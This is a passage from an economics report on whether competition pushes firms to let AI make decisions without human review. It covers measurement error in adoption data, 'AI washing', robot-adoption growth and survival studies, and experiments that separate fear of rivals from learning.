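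Agreement on 87.2% of sentences also does not mean that Rice and Guerrini's study is right about 87.2% of firms. In the March 2026 version, the precision and recall figures imply that the model wrongly gave a 1 to about 21% of the sentences that did not describe adoption. Calls with any AI sentences had about five on average. If the mistakes were independent, a call with five sentences and no real adoption would have a 68% chance of being positive. The real chance is probably lower, because sentences from the same call tend to be alike and the two-quarter rule removes some of these errors.

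Correcting the total does not identify the misclassified firms, so the errors still affect any comparison of firms' results. In the example, about 32% of the flagged firms really delegate, as do 0.6% of the others. If delegation raised growth by 10 percentage points, flagged firms would appear to grow only about 3.2 points faster. Rice and Guerrini's simpler before-and-after comparison is consistent with this: the employment effect grew from −1.4 to −2.7 points when they required a confidence score of at least 90. Alternatively, firms that described their AI use more clearly may have made bigger changes.

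### False claims and silence

A classifier can read a sentence correctly and still be wrong about the company, because the sentence may be untrue. Regulators and researchers call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with overstating their use of AI. Risk Management Magazine's *Criminally Overhyped* (2026) describes this as the agency's first enforcement action for AI washing. In 2025 the SEC also charged Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, over misleading statements about an AI product, a case that Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) cite in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*

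These three prosecutions show that false claims occur, but they are too few to show how common such claims are. If enforcement made companies more careful after March 2024, claims of full automation could also have become rarer even while real delegation was increasing.

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, looked for exaggerated claims about AI at 721 American companies outside the technology industry. The study compared what managers said about AI in their prepared remarks with the share of the company's jobs that involved AI, taken from employees' online résumés. More talk about AI did not predict more AI jobs, even two years later, but it was associated with a short-term rise in the share price. Managers whose pay depended more on that price were more likely to increase their talk about AI without a matching increase in hiring. Li tried to make the comparison fair by keeping only statements about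 AI that companies were developing themselves, so the results provide little evidence about an insurer that buys its claims software from another company.

Companies also have reasons to say too little. A detailed account of an automated process could help competitors copy it. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that being specific about AI risks could expose a company to legal claims or alarm investors. A health insurer whose doctors reject claims without opening the files has a reason not to say so on an earnings call. Among the 9,821 British reports, Jaworski and Sutton found only four that described harm AI had caused. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026), a study of more than 7,800 corporate filings found that about two-thirds of AI disclosures emphasised benefits and left out significant risks.

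Researchers usually treat a company that doesn't mention AI in its filings or earnings calls as a non-adopter, so comparisons between firms can misclassify companies that use AI without saying so. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) has the same problem with job advertisements. It identifies adopters by their advertisements for people to build generative AI into the company's work, which misses firms whose employees simply start using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge this, and that counting such firms as non-adopters probably makes the effects of AI look smaller than they are.

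### How rivalry could distort the measure

Random errors make an effect harder to find. Errors that depend on competition are worse because they can make an effect appear where none exists.

There is some evidence that competition changes what companies say. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, measured the competitive pressure on a company by dividing its competitors' accumulated research spending by its own, giving more weight to competitors with similar products. Ju then ranked each company among its peers on two ten-level scales, one for how much it said about its past AI investment and one for the share of its employees with AI skills. A company that ranked higher on the first scale than on the second counted as overstating its investment.

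A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure widened the gap between the ranks by 0.784 levels, about 15% of the gap's standard deviation. Companies under more pressure invested more in AI and talked more about it, but their talk increased more than their investment.

Part of this pattern could come from the way Ju measured pressure. A company that spends little on research automatically scores high, and it may also employ few AI specialists, which would make its claims look inflated. To address this, Ju used tax credits that encouraged research by competitors in other states but did not directly affect the company, and the result held. In a later version, *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, Ju (2026) found that the effect was weaker where companies were most worried about revealing valuable information to competitors.

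Exaggerated claims of automation would bias a test of competitive delegation. Suppose that 5% of firms truly let AI act alone in both a market with few rivals and a market with many. With the classifier that is right 90% of the time, 14% of firms in the first market appear to delegate. In the second, competition leads some firms to claim automation they do not have, so the classifier wrongly flags 15% of the non-delegating firms instead of 10%, and 18.75% of firms appear to delegate. A researcher would conclude that more competition leads to more delegation, although the true shares are equal.

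The correction formula would make this mistake larger. With the same error rates for both markets, it would return the correct 5% for the first but 10.9% for the second, so delegation would seem to have more than doubled. Hand-labelling more sentences would not help, since the labellers would read the same false claims.

A test of whether firms respond to particular rivals has a similar weakness. When one insurer announces that software now settles its claims, analysts are likely to ask other insurers about it on their next calls. Those insurers may start talking about automation without changing how they handle claims. Using only managers' prepared remarks, as Li did, would exclude their answers to analysts but not remarks prepared in anticipation of the questions. Where companies prefer to hide what they are doing from competitors, the bias would run the other way and could conceal a real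 response.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a section on AI governance in companies' annual filings. If companies had to report there how many decisions were automated and how many of those a person had checked, researchers would no longer have to infer delegation from managers' choice of words. Companies could still report false numbers, but a regulator could compare them with the companies' logs.

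Until then, researchers could compare what companies say with how many reviewers they employ. Li and Ju both counted AI specialists, but an insurer that buys its software may not need them. An insurer that has stopped checking claims should need fewer clerks per claim. If insurers with many rivals said more often that AI acts alone, but their clerk numbers fell no faster than other insurers', competition would probably have changed their statements more than their practices.

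## Growth and survival of automating and non-automating firms

If competitive delegation works as the verbal argument describes, firms that keep human review should lose customers to firms that drop it, and some should close. Sales, payroll and closure records can test this without relying on what managers say about AI. The longest records cover robots and other factory technology, and they show automating firms taking business from their rivals, but too slowly to transform an industry within a few years.

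### Splitting a rise in delegation into its parts

An industry's average delegation share can rise in four ways. Existing firms can delegate more, business can move to firms that already delegate more, new firms can enter with high delegation shares, and firms with low shares can close. All four happen in this invented insurance market over five years.

| Insurer | Share of claims, start | Share of claims, end | Delegation share, start | Delegation share, end |
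|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 20% | closed | 10% | – |
| D | not yet open | 15% | – | 90% |

Average delegation, weighted by each insurer's share of claims, rises from 34% to 54%. To break down this 20-point rise, let s be an insurer's share of claims, d its delegation share and D the market average. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end, Δ is the change between them, and a bar is the average of the start and end values.

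| Source of the rise | Formula | Insurers | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-firm change | Σ s̄Δd | A and B | 3.75 |
| Shift of market share | Σ Δs(d̄ − D̄) | A and B | 2.55 |
| Entry | Σ s₁(d₁ − D̄) | D | 6.90 |
| Exit | −Σ s₀(d₀ − D̄) | C | 6.80 |

The selection effect is the sum of the shift in market share and exit, which is 9.35 points. Entry is separate because insurer D had no earlier practice to change or business to expand.

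Many studies include only firms that were in business throughout. Such a study would cover only A and B here, and would find a rise of 7.6 points instead of 20.

The split does not measure motives, so competitive pressure could be strong even though the selection effect is small, if managers react to rivals before their firms lose much business.

### Robots in French and Spanish factories

None of the available growth studies measures delegation shares, so robot adoption is the closest substitute. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. It used a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to identify 598 firms that bought industrial robots. These adopters were 1% of the firms but employed 20% of the workers.

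Over the five years, the adopters' value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) grew by about 20% more (0.204 log points) than that of firms in the same industry and area with similar initial size and productivity. Weighting firms by employment reduced the gap to 0.094 log points, so larger adopters gained less. Adopters also increased their employment by about 11% more than other firms did.

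Adopters took some of this growth from competitors. For each firm, the researchers calculated the share of sales in its markets that belonged to other firms that had bought robots. A 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with 2.5% lower employment at the firm and 2.1% lower value added, though the confidence interval for value added included zero. They estimated that robot adoption in their sample reduced industry employment by 3.2%, with adopters' hiring adding 0.7% and competitors' losses subtracting 3.9%. These results are direct evidence of business stealing, but the industry estimate leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries.

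The study cannot show whether robots drove competitors out of business, because every firm in the sample was active from 2010 to 2015. If some competitors closed, the true losses were larger.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found that adopters' labour shares, the part of value added that goes to workers, fell relative to those of other firms. Because adopters were large from the start, this fall lowered the labour share of French manufacturing as a whole by 2.68 points, while their expansion lowered it by only 0.14 points. Rising labour shares at other firms offset most of the decline. These results suggest that changes within large firms can matter far more over five years than those firms' growth, although a labour share is not a delegation share.

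*Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, which asked about robots every four years. It estimates that adopting robots raised a firm's output by almost 25% within four years and its employment by about 10%. Firms that never used robots lost about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to half.

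They also estimated that about two-thirds of the productivity gains from robots came from improvements within adopting firms and one-third from workers moving to those firms. This estimate again included only firms present throughout, so it left out any gains from unproductive firms closing. The size of the gains is also uncertain. The later version of the paper (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used a different method and found small productivity gains, and only at firms that also exported.

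### Closures among firms without the technology

In the Spanish survey, a firm without robots became about 2.4 percentage points more likely to close in the next period when robot users' share of its industry's sales rose from zero to half. When Koch and colleagues controlled for other changes in each industry, the estimate was 2.1 points and its confidence interval included zero. The evidence that automation by rivals makes closure more likely is therefore weaker than the evidence on jobs and output.

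Another problem is that they counted a firm as a robot user if it had robots at any time in the survey, and a firm that stays open longer has more chances to buy them.

Suppose that 1,000 identical insurers each have a 10% chance of closing every year, whether or not they adopt a claims system. After five years about 590 remain, and half of them adopt the system. After ten years, 59% of the adopters are still open, compared with 25% of the insurers that never adopted it. The whole gap arises because an insurer had to survive five years to count as an adopter.

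Older American studies avoid most of this problem by recording a factory's technology near the start and later checking whether the factory closed. Doms, Dunne and Roberts (1995), in *The Role of Technology Use in the Survival and Growth of Manufacturing Plants*, found that factories with advanced technology grew faster and were less likely to fail, even after accounting for age and productivity. But the results for technology changed when they also accounted for size. Large factories use more technology and close less often, so part of the apparent benefit may come from being large.

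*Trade, Technology, and Plant Performance* (Jensen and Musick, 1996) compares high-tech factories with others of similar size, using a 1988 survey of about 10,000 American factories in five industries, including machinery and electronics. A factory counted as high-tech if it used more advanced technologies than the median factory in its size class. The table shows the percentage of factories that survived from 1987 to 1992.

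| Employees in 1987 | Low-tech, no exports | High-tech, no exports | Low-tech exporter | High-tech exporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 69% | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| 100–249 | 72% | 84% | 84% | 89% |
| 250–499 | 77% | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| 500 or more | 81% | 92% | 91% | 93% |

Among factories that did not export, high technology use was associated with a survival rate about 8 percentage points higher, after adjustment for size and industry. Exporting was associated with a similar advantage, about 9 points among low-tech factories. Exporting is not a form of automation, so both figures may partly reflect good management or products. Jensen and Musick cautioned against interpreting their results as causal.

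*Restructuring and Layoffs in the Industry 4.0 Era*, a more recent European study, covers manufacturers from 2013 to 2020. Firms with more exposure to advanced technology restructured less often, and when they did, they were less likely to close and more likely to cut part of their workforce. The study measured exposure partly by how common the technology was in each firm's industry, so it does not compare adopters with their direct rivals.

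### Better firms adopt first

Firms that automate tend to be larger than others before they automate. In France, 13% of firms in the top 1% of their industry by sales bought robots, while almost none in the bottom fifth did. In Spain, firms in the top quarter by output were 15 percentage points more likely than firms in the bottom quarter to adopt robots later, even after Koch and colleagues allowed for differences such as skills and exports.

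Following the same factories over time can help separate the effect of technology from the quality of the firms that choose it. *The Effect Of Technology Use On Productivity Growth* (1996), by Robert McGuckin, Mary Streitwieser and Mark Doms, linked 1988 and 1993 surveys of American factories, some of which had taken part in both. According to Jensen and Musick, the three researchers found that factories with more advanced technology were more productive, but that changes in technology use were not correlated with changes in productivity. The three concluded that technology probably helps, but that better factories are also more likely to adopt it.

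Statistical adjustment may not fully account for growth that began before firms adopted robots. Koch and colleagues tested for such growth. Without adjustment, a firm's output was about 7% higher than expected four years before the survey recorded it as a user. When they reweighted the data to make adopters and non-adopters more alike, the estimate was still about 7%, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Some of the growth after adoption may therefore have happened anyway.

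The selection effect occurs whatever the cause of the growth gap. If well-run insurers both delegate more and grow faster, business moves to firms that delegate more, even if delegation contributes nothing to their growth. But the cause matters to an insurer deciding whether to keep its clerks, because dismissing them will not help it catch up if delegation does not produce the growth.

### How long selection would take

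The French estimates can be used to work out how quickly selection could change an industry. Let S be the adopters' share of output. If their output grows by g more than other firms' every five years, measured in logarithms, the ratio S/(1 − S) is multiplied by e^g every five years. The time needed to go from a share S₀ to a share S₁ is therefore

T = 5 × [ln(S₁/(1 − S₁)) − ln(S₀/(1 − S₀))] / g

Suppose adopters start with 20% of output, so the ratio of their output to non-adopters' is 0.25. When they reach half of output, the ratio is 1, and its logarithm has risen by ln 4, or 1.386. With a five-year growth gap of 0.204, selection alone would take 5 × 1.386/0.204, or about 34 years, to produce this change. With the employment-weighted gap of 0.094, it would take about 74 years. The weighted estimate is probably the better guide, because large firms account for most of the output that shifts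 between firms.

These figures leave out closures. The American factory data give a rough idea of how much closures could widen the growth gap. About 71% of low-tech factories that did not export survived for five years, and the adjusted figure for high-tech ones was about 79%. This difference is equivalent to an extra gap of ln(0.79/0.71), or about 0.106. It probably overstates the effect on output, because small factories close most often.

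| Growth gap over five years | Where it comes from | Adopters' share after five years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.094 | France, weighted by employment | 21.5% | 74 |
| 0.204 | France, every firm counted equally | 23.5% | 34 |
| 0.200 | French weighted gap plus American closures | 23.4% | 35 |
| 0.310 | French unweighted gap plus American closures | 25.4% | 22 |
| 1.386 | Gap needed to reach half in five years | 50.0% | 5 |

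To reach half of output in five years, adopters would have to quadruple in size relative to other firms. Even the slower timetables hold only if the growth gap never closes. If robots bring a one-time improvement that firms fully absorb within five years, the adopters' share could stop rising at 21.5% or 23.5%.

The effect on average delegation would be smaller still. If adopters delegated 70% of their decisions and other firms 10%, the French growth gaps would raise the average by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points in five years. If average delegation rose by 20 points in that time, nearly all of the increase would have to come from existing firms delegating more or from new firms. New firms usually start small, so existing firms would probably account for most of it.

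The Census Bureau's AI figures provide a separate check. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to about 25% in a year. This measure counts every business equally, so businesses that use AI cannot raise it by growing larger. Closures alone could have produced the rise only if about a third of the businesses not using AI had closed within the year and every business using it had stayed open. New businesses alone could have produced it only if they equalled about 9% of existing ones and all used AI. If 40% of those new businesses used AI, they would have raised the share by about two percentage points. Most of the increase must therefore have come from existing businesses starting to use AI.

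Rapid delegation thus depends mainly on managers' decisions. Within a decade, at least, a cautious insurer is more likely to replace its clerks with AI than to disappear because it kept them.

### Growth and new firms in the AI era

The longest study of AI investment so far does not suggest that AI produces larger growth gaps than robots did, but it predates generative AI, so larger gaps remain possible. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured AI investment at listed American companies by the share of employees with AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share from 2010 to 2018 was associated with about 19.5% more sales over the same period. That is a slower pace than the unweighted French estimate, although the two comparisons measure different things.

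The growth also had a different source from the one competitive delegation describes. Companies that invested more in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, but their sales per worker did not change. Babina and colleagues concluded that AI had helped companies develop products, and found no support for cost cutting as the explanation for the growth. Industries that invested more also grew overall, so AI investors were not just taking sales from other listed companies.

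Evidence from the generative AI period is more mixed. Among the listed firms that Rice and Guerrini identified from earnings calls, revenue growth showed no clear change after adoption. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found faster growth, but only at firms that spent heavily on AI. The study combined payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, with employment histories from online profiles for 21,559 American firms. It counted firms as adopters if they had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

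Among firms that adopted AI, the third that spent the most on it per employee increased their headcount by about 10% over the two years after adoption, compared with similar heavy spenders that had not yet adopted. Their customer service staff grew by about 6%. Other adopters showed no detectable change. Adopters had already been growing faster than firms that never adopted, so later adopters served as the comparison group. Even so, in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, headcount already differed between the heavy spenders and their comparison group.

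The gap also widened over time, to about 57% after 24 months, though with a wide margin of error. If it kept widening at that rate, selection could work much faster than it did with robots. But the heavy spenders averaged only 27 employees and together employed about 1.8% of the workers in the sample. Even at that rate, they would need about 18 years to employ half of those workers.

This study cannot measure closures either. Kharazian and colleagues kept a firm's record for a given month only if the firm had at least five employees and spent at least $5,000 through Ramp, so a firm that failed would drop out of the data.

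New firms may spread delegation faster than growing ones, because they have no existing reviewers to dismiss. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. It used the jobs each start-up's employees held just before ChatGPT's release to estimate the share of its work that generative AI could affect. A start-up with all its work exposed would have cut its staff by about 8% after the release. The average start-up had 31% of its work exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.4%.

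More exposed start-ups were also more likely to raise venture capital. In markets with above-average exposure, the number of new start-ups rose by about 6%, but new start-ups were about 7% smaller. Total start-up employment in those markets hardly changed, because hiring at new firms offset the cuts at existing ones.

These results are consistent with new firms needing fewer people, but they do not give the entry term in the decomposition. Calculating that term would require the new firms' delegation shares and the number of decisions they make. The main results do not include failure rates. More funding probably helps start-ups survive, but it could also let some postpone failure.

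### Why concentration might rise and then fall

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) predict that large early adopters of AI will keep taking business from other firms only at first. In their model, using AI involves a fixed cost, so the largest and most productive firms adopt it first. When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it can produce more cheaply and gain market share, which raises concentration. At the same time, more of the smaller firms find AI worth the fixed cost, and they win back some of that business.

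While few firms use AI, the gains of large users raise concentration more than adoption by smaller firms lowers it, but this later reverses. In the model calibrated to American data, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The researchers put current use at about 18% and expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further.

The number of firms that could use AI is fixed in this model, so none of them opens or closes. When the researchers describe the entry of smaller adopters, they mean that existing firms start using AI. In the decomposition, the early rise in concentration reflects a selection effect, and within-firm change at smaller firms later reverses that rise.

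Data on listed companies partly fit the prediction. Across nearly 90 industries, Firooz and colleagues compared changes in concentration with changes in the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in that share was associated with an 8-point larger rise in the leading company's share of industry sales. The link largely disappeared from 2019 to 2025, when the corresponding figure was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

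That is different from a fall in concentration, which the model predicts for the future. The location of the peak in concentration is also uncertain, since survey estimates of American AI use range from 18% to 78%. A better test would track concentration in each industry, along with AI use among its large firms and among its small firms. If small firms adopted AI and concentration kept rising, the model's main prediction would be wrong.

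The model also predicts that profit margins can rise even when concentration falls. When cheaper AI drives adoption, the firms that use it keep part of their cost savings, and the average gap between prices and costs rises. In the data, AI advertisements were associated with rising margins in both periods. Falling concentration would therefore be poor evidence that pressure on profits had increased.

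### Survival and the removal of human review

The studies cited here compare firms with and without robots, advanced machinery, AI spending or AI skills. None compares the growth or survival of firms that removed human review with that of firms that kept it, so the advantages they report could come entirely from firms that kept their reviewers.

A study of review would compare firms using similar software and record the date when each one stopped checking a particular type of decision. One suitable method is a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a firm closes at a given time if it has stayed open until then:

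h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βR(t) + γA(t) + δx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline closure rate, A(t) becomes 1 when the firm starts using the software, R(t) becomes 1 when it removes human review, and x covers characteristics such as size, age and earlier growth. If β were −0.2, firms that had removed review would close at a rate about 18% lower than similar users that had kept it. Because R(t) stays 0 until a firm removes review, the years it survived before then would not count in favour of removing review.

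To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between five-year closure rates of 29% and 21%, such a study would need about 460 firms with review and 460 without. For a difference between 29% and 27%, it would need about 7,900 in each group. It should also count takeovers separately from failures, since a rival may buy an insurer because the insurer is doing well.

Automating could help a firm grow but make it less likely to survive. An insurer that stops having people review its liability policies may cut prices and grow quickly for several years before its mistakes turn into claims. During those years, insurers that kept their reviewers would appear to be losing. The study would have to run long enough for those claims to arrive.

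## Experiments and natural experiments that separate rivalry from cost saving

Growth and closure records can show which firms gained business, but not why their managers automated. Claims software gets cheaper for every insurer at about the same time, so the data look the same whether insurers fear their rivals, copy them or ignore them.

### Why a regression on rivals' choices fails

Let y be an insurer's delegation share, s the amount it saves by automating a claim, and r the average delegation share it expects among its rivals. A simple model of its choice is

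y = a + bs + cr

Here b measures the cost-saving motive, c measures the response to rivals, and a covers everything else. (In the baseline layoff model c is zero, and the number of rivals affects a.) If all the insurers in a market have the same saving and forecast each other correctly, r equals y, and the equation becomes

y = (a + bs)/(1 − c)

Each dollar saved therefore raises the delegation share by b/(1 − c), and data from such markets show only this ratio, not b and c separately. In the earlier example of falling claims costs, both analysts get 1.67 points, one with b = 1.67 and c = 0, the other with b = 0.83 and c = 0.5.

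The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who saw a person and their reflection move together, but knew nothing about mirrors, could not tell which caused the other to move.

A regression of each insurer's delegation share on its rival's cannot separate rivalry from cost saving. In a large sample of markets with two insurers each, the slope is 0.8 if insurers ignore each other but market-wide factors such as wages and software prices account for 80% of the variation in delegation. If there are no market-wide factors and each insurer matches a fraction c of its rival's share, the slope is 2c/(1 + c²), which is also 0.8 when c is one half. Controlling for market-wide factors works only if the researcher can measure all of them, including the new tax breaks and labour shortages that Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* gives as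 examples.

To separate rivalry from cost saving, we need something that changes what a firm expects of its rivals without changing the firm's own cost saving. Researchers have done this with information, and governments sometimes do it unintentionally.

### Telling firms how many rivals invest in AI

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran one large experiment of this kind, reported in *Innovation without borders?*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper. They added questions to the ECB's regular survey of firms in Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain. The fieldwork took place between 19 November and 15 December 2025, according to the trial's registration, *Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann, 2025). The analysis covers the 3,316 firms that answered all the key questions. More than half had fewer than 15 employees,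 and a senior manager answered for each firm, usually by telephone.

Managers first guessed what percentage of firms in their own sector, size class and country had invested in AI by June 2025. They also guessed the percentages for similar firms in Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers then read the actual percentages, taken from an earlier round of the survey, to managers at a randomly chosen half of the firms. For instance, the manager of a Belgian trading company with at least 50 employees would have heard that 67% of similar Belgian firms had invested. Some of the percentages were rough, including this one, which came from 18 firms. Finally, all the managers forecast how many similar firms would invest in AI over the next 12 months and said what percentage of their own firm's investment they expected to go into AI.

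Most managers had guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for domestic firms and 7 for foreign ones. The information raised their forecasts and their own plans.

| Average answer | Firms without the information | Firms with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic rivals expected to invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Similar firms in Germany, France and Italy expected to invest in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% |
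| Share of the firm's own investment planned for AI | 8.3% | 10.1% |

Firms received both percentages or neither, so these averages cannot show which one mattered. To separate them, Baumann and colleagues used the size of each firm's mistakes, because a manager who had guessed correctly learned nothing new. They compared informed firms with uninformed firms that had made the same mistakes. For every 10 points by which a manager had underestimated domestic rivals, the information raised the domestic forecast by 2.59 points, the foreign forecast by 0.36 and the firm's planned AI share by 1.40. For every 10 points by which a manager had underestimated foreign firms, it raised the two forecasts by 1.54 and 4.34 points and lowered the planned share by 0.09. If θ is the effect of a one-point higher forecast on the firm's own plans, with subscripts for domestic and foreign, then

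2.59θ_d + 0.36θ_f = 1.40

1.54θ_d + 4.34θ_f = −0.09

The solution is a domestic effect of θ_d = 0.57 (margin of error about 0.33) and a foreign effect of θ_f = −0.22 (margin of error about 0.31). The domestic effect is clearly above zero, but the foreign effect could be zero. For German, French and Italian firms, the "foreign" group included their own country, but the pattern was the same in the other nine countries, where the domestic effect was 0.52.

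These results are good evidence that expectations about rivals can change a firm's AI plans. Managers who only wanted to give an agreeable answer would probably have responded to the foreign percentage too.

### What the 0.57 measures

The 0.57 is not an estimate of c, because the forecast and the outcome have different units. The forecast is how many domestic rivals will invest anything in AI, while the outcome is how much of its own investment a firm plans to put into AI. If a manager expects 10 more of every 100 domestic rivals to invest, the firm's planned AI share rises by 5.7 percentage points, for example from 8.3% to 14%.

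That is a very large response. About three-quarters of the uninformed firms planned to spend something on AI, and those firms planned to put an average of about 11% of their investment into it. If 10 more of every 100 rivals did the same, the rivals' average AI share would rise by only 1.1 points. A firm that responded by adding 5.7 points would be raising its share about five times as much as its rivals had, and if every firm did so, each round of increases would prompt a larger one, without limit. More likely, managers who heard a high percentage also concluded that their rivals were spending heavily, or that AI was worth more than they had thought. They may also have stated plans that they would not fully carry out.

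The information also had no clear effect on whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all. The estimate was positive (0.54), but its margin of error was 0.77. The evidence therefore mainly concerns how much firms already interested in AI planned to spend.

### Fear of rivals or learning from them

A firm may follow its rivals in using AI because it fears them or because it learns from them that AI is profitable, and only the first motive is competitive pressure. Either motive could explain why domestic firms had more influence than foreign ones, because domestic firms compete for the same customers and work under similar conditions, so their choices are more informative.

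A perfect monopolist could still learn from other firms but would have no rival to fear, so a response based on fear should be stronger where there is more domestic competition. Baumann and colleagues looked for this difference in four comparisons between markets. The table gives the effect of a one-point higher domestic forecast, followed by the change in plans for every 10 points by which a manager had underestimated domestic rivals.

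| Firms with probably more domestic competition, compared with the rest | Effect of forecast: more competition | Effect of forecast: less competition | Change in plans: more competition | Change in plans: less competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated markets | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Lower sales | 0.84 | 0.43 | 1.78 | 1.25 |
| Sectors with little international trade | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.56 | 1.09 |
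| Lower exports | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

In all four comparisons, the forecast had a larger effect where competition was probably stronger, but each difference is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The comparison by market concentration is particularly weak. Firms in more and less concentrated markets changed their plans by almost the same amount when they learned of a mistake. The estimated effect is twice as large in less concentrated markets mainly because it is the change in plans divided by the change in forecasts, and managers there revised their forecasts less. The researchers had also registered access to credit, not market concentration, as their planned comparison.

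*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an Italian experiment that suggests the opposite. The researchers told about half of roughly 3,080 firms in a Bank of Italy survey what share of similar firms used AI or robots. This information raised the share planning to use robots by 2027 from 37.6% to 44.3%. Each extra percentage point of expected adoption among rivals raised a firm's chance of adopting robots by 0.70 percentage points. The response was somewhat larger in concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins, but these differences were also too imprecise to be reliable. The researchers concluded that learning must play some part.

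The same experiment found no significant effect on firms' plans to use AI. This conflicts less with the ECB experiment than it seems to, because the Italian experiment measured whether firms would use AI, and the ECB experiment found no clear change in that kind of answer either. The Italian estimates are also compatible with an increase of up to about 7 points for predictive AI and 5 for generative AI.

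The most useful evidence on fear and learning comes from Germany. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024) is the registration for an experiment with about 6,000 firms. One group would hear about studies in which AI raised productivity, another would hear how common AI was in its industry, and a third would hear neither. Separating the two messages helps because managers can learn about AI from the productivity studies without learning anything about their rivals.

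*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that the messages made managers more optimistic about AI's productivity. Firms whose respondent had a lot of authority were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. News about the industry also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, as they might if they expected tougher competition. It made firms that did not yet use AI more optimistic about their business. That optimism is hard to explain by fear alone, since a manager who felt threatened should have expected worse results. Learning therefore seems to have mattered more than fear for firms that still had to decide about AI.

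### Shocks that lower only the rivals' costs

A grant or tax break can change what rivals actually do, whereas information can change what a manager expects. For example, the government might give one of two insurers in a market a grant that raises its saving by $30 per claim. If the insurers ignore each other and b is 1.67, the insurer with the grant raises its delegation share by 50 points and the other's share doesn't change. If b is 0.83 and each insurer matches half of the other's delegation, their shares rise by about 33 and 17 points. Dividing 17 by 33 gives the response to rivals, c = 0.5.

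Cullen and colleagues describe several studies with a similar logic. One, by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors in 2013, used changes in American federal and state tax incentives for research. Ju later used the same kind of variation to study companies' claims about AI. Another, published by Jianjing Lin in 2023, examined electronic medical records at American hospitals, many of which belong to chains. It relied on chains' decisions in other cities, which can influence whether a chain's local hospital adopts the records without directly changing the costs of a competing hospital across town. Neither study measured whether organisations stopped checking automated decisions, but the hospital method would work well for insurers with branches in several states.

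Firms do not always respond to competitors. In an experiment with Ethiopian firms, Girum Abebe and co-authors studied whether competition affected investment in management training and found that firms did not feel threatened by it.

Even a grant that goes only to rivals can affect other firms' costs. If the subsidised insurer dismisses its clerks, they may accept lower pay elsewhere, which makes human review cheaper for its competitor and could hide competitive pressure. If the grant helps the software company improve its product, every insurer gains a reason to automate, which could look like competitive pressure. The competitor may also lose customers, as French manufacturers did when their rivals bought robots, and so have fewer claims and need fewer clerks. The study should therefore measure the competitor's review rate instead of its number of clerks.

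### Turkey's minimum wage and the cost-saving motive

A sudden rise in wages makes automation more attractive even if the technology stays the same. In 2016 Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5%. *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) used trade records to identify which manufacturers then imported industrial robots. It compared firms by the share of their workers who earned roughly the minimum wage in 2015, because the increase raised labor costs more at firms where that share was higher.

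The paper found no significant effect of the minimum-wage rise on robot imports across all firms. Most Turkish manufacturers are small, and only 716 of about 465,600 had ever imported a robot. The paper did find an effect among larger firms. At medium-sized firms, each extra percentage point in the share of workers on the minimum wage raised the likelihood of importing robots by 0.4%. For large firms, the paper gives 2.7% in its abstract and 2% in its results.

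This is evidence for the cost-saving motive because the study compared firms in the same industry and year. If the wage rise led a whole industry to automate, and firms then reacted to one another, that shared reaction would largely cancel out of the comparison. In the equation, comparing firms within an industry of many firms measures b, while comparing whole industries measures b/(1 − c).

Researchers could estimate the response to rivals, c, by comparing insurers both within and across markets. Suppose an extra dollar of savings raised an insurer's delegation share by 0.83 points relative to other insurers in its market, but markets where every insurer saved an extra dollar had shares 1.67 points higher. Then 1 − c would be 0.83/1.67, and c would be about 0.5. The estimate would be wrong if markets with expensive clerks also had better software or looser rules. Researchers could test the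 response more directly by comparing firms with the same share of minimum-wage workers to see whether those whose closest rivals employed more such workers bought more robots.

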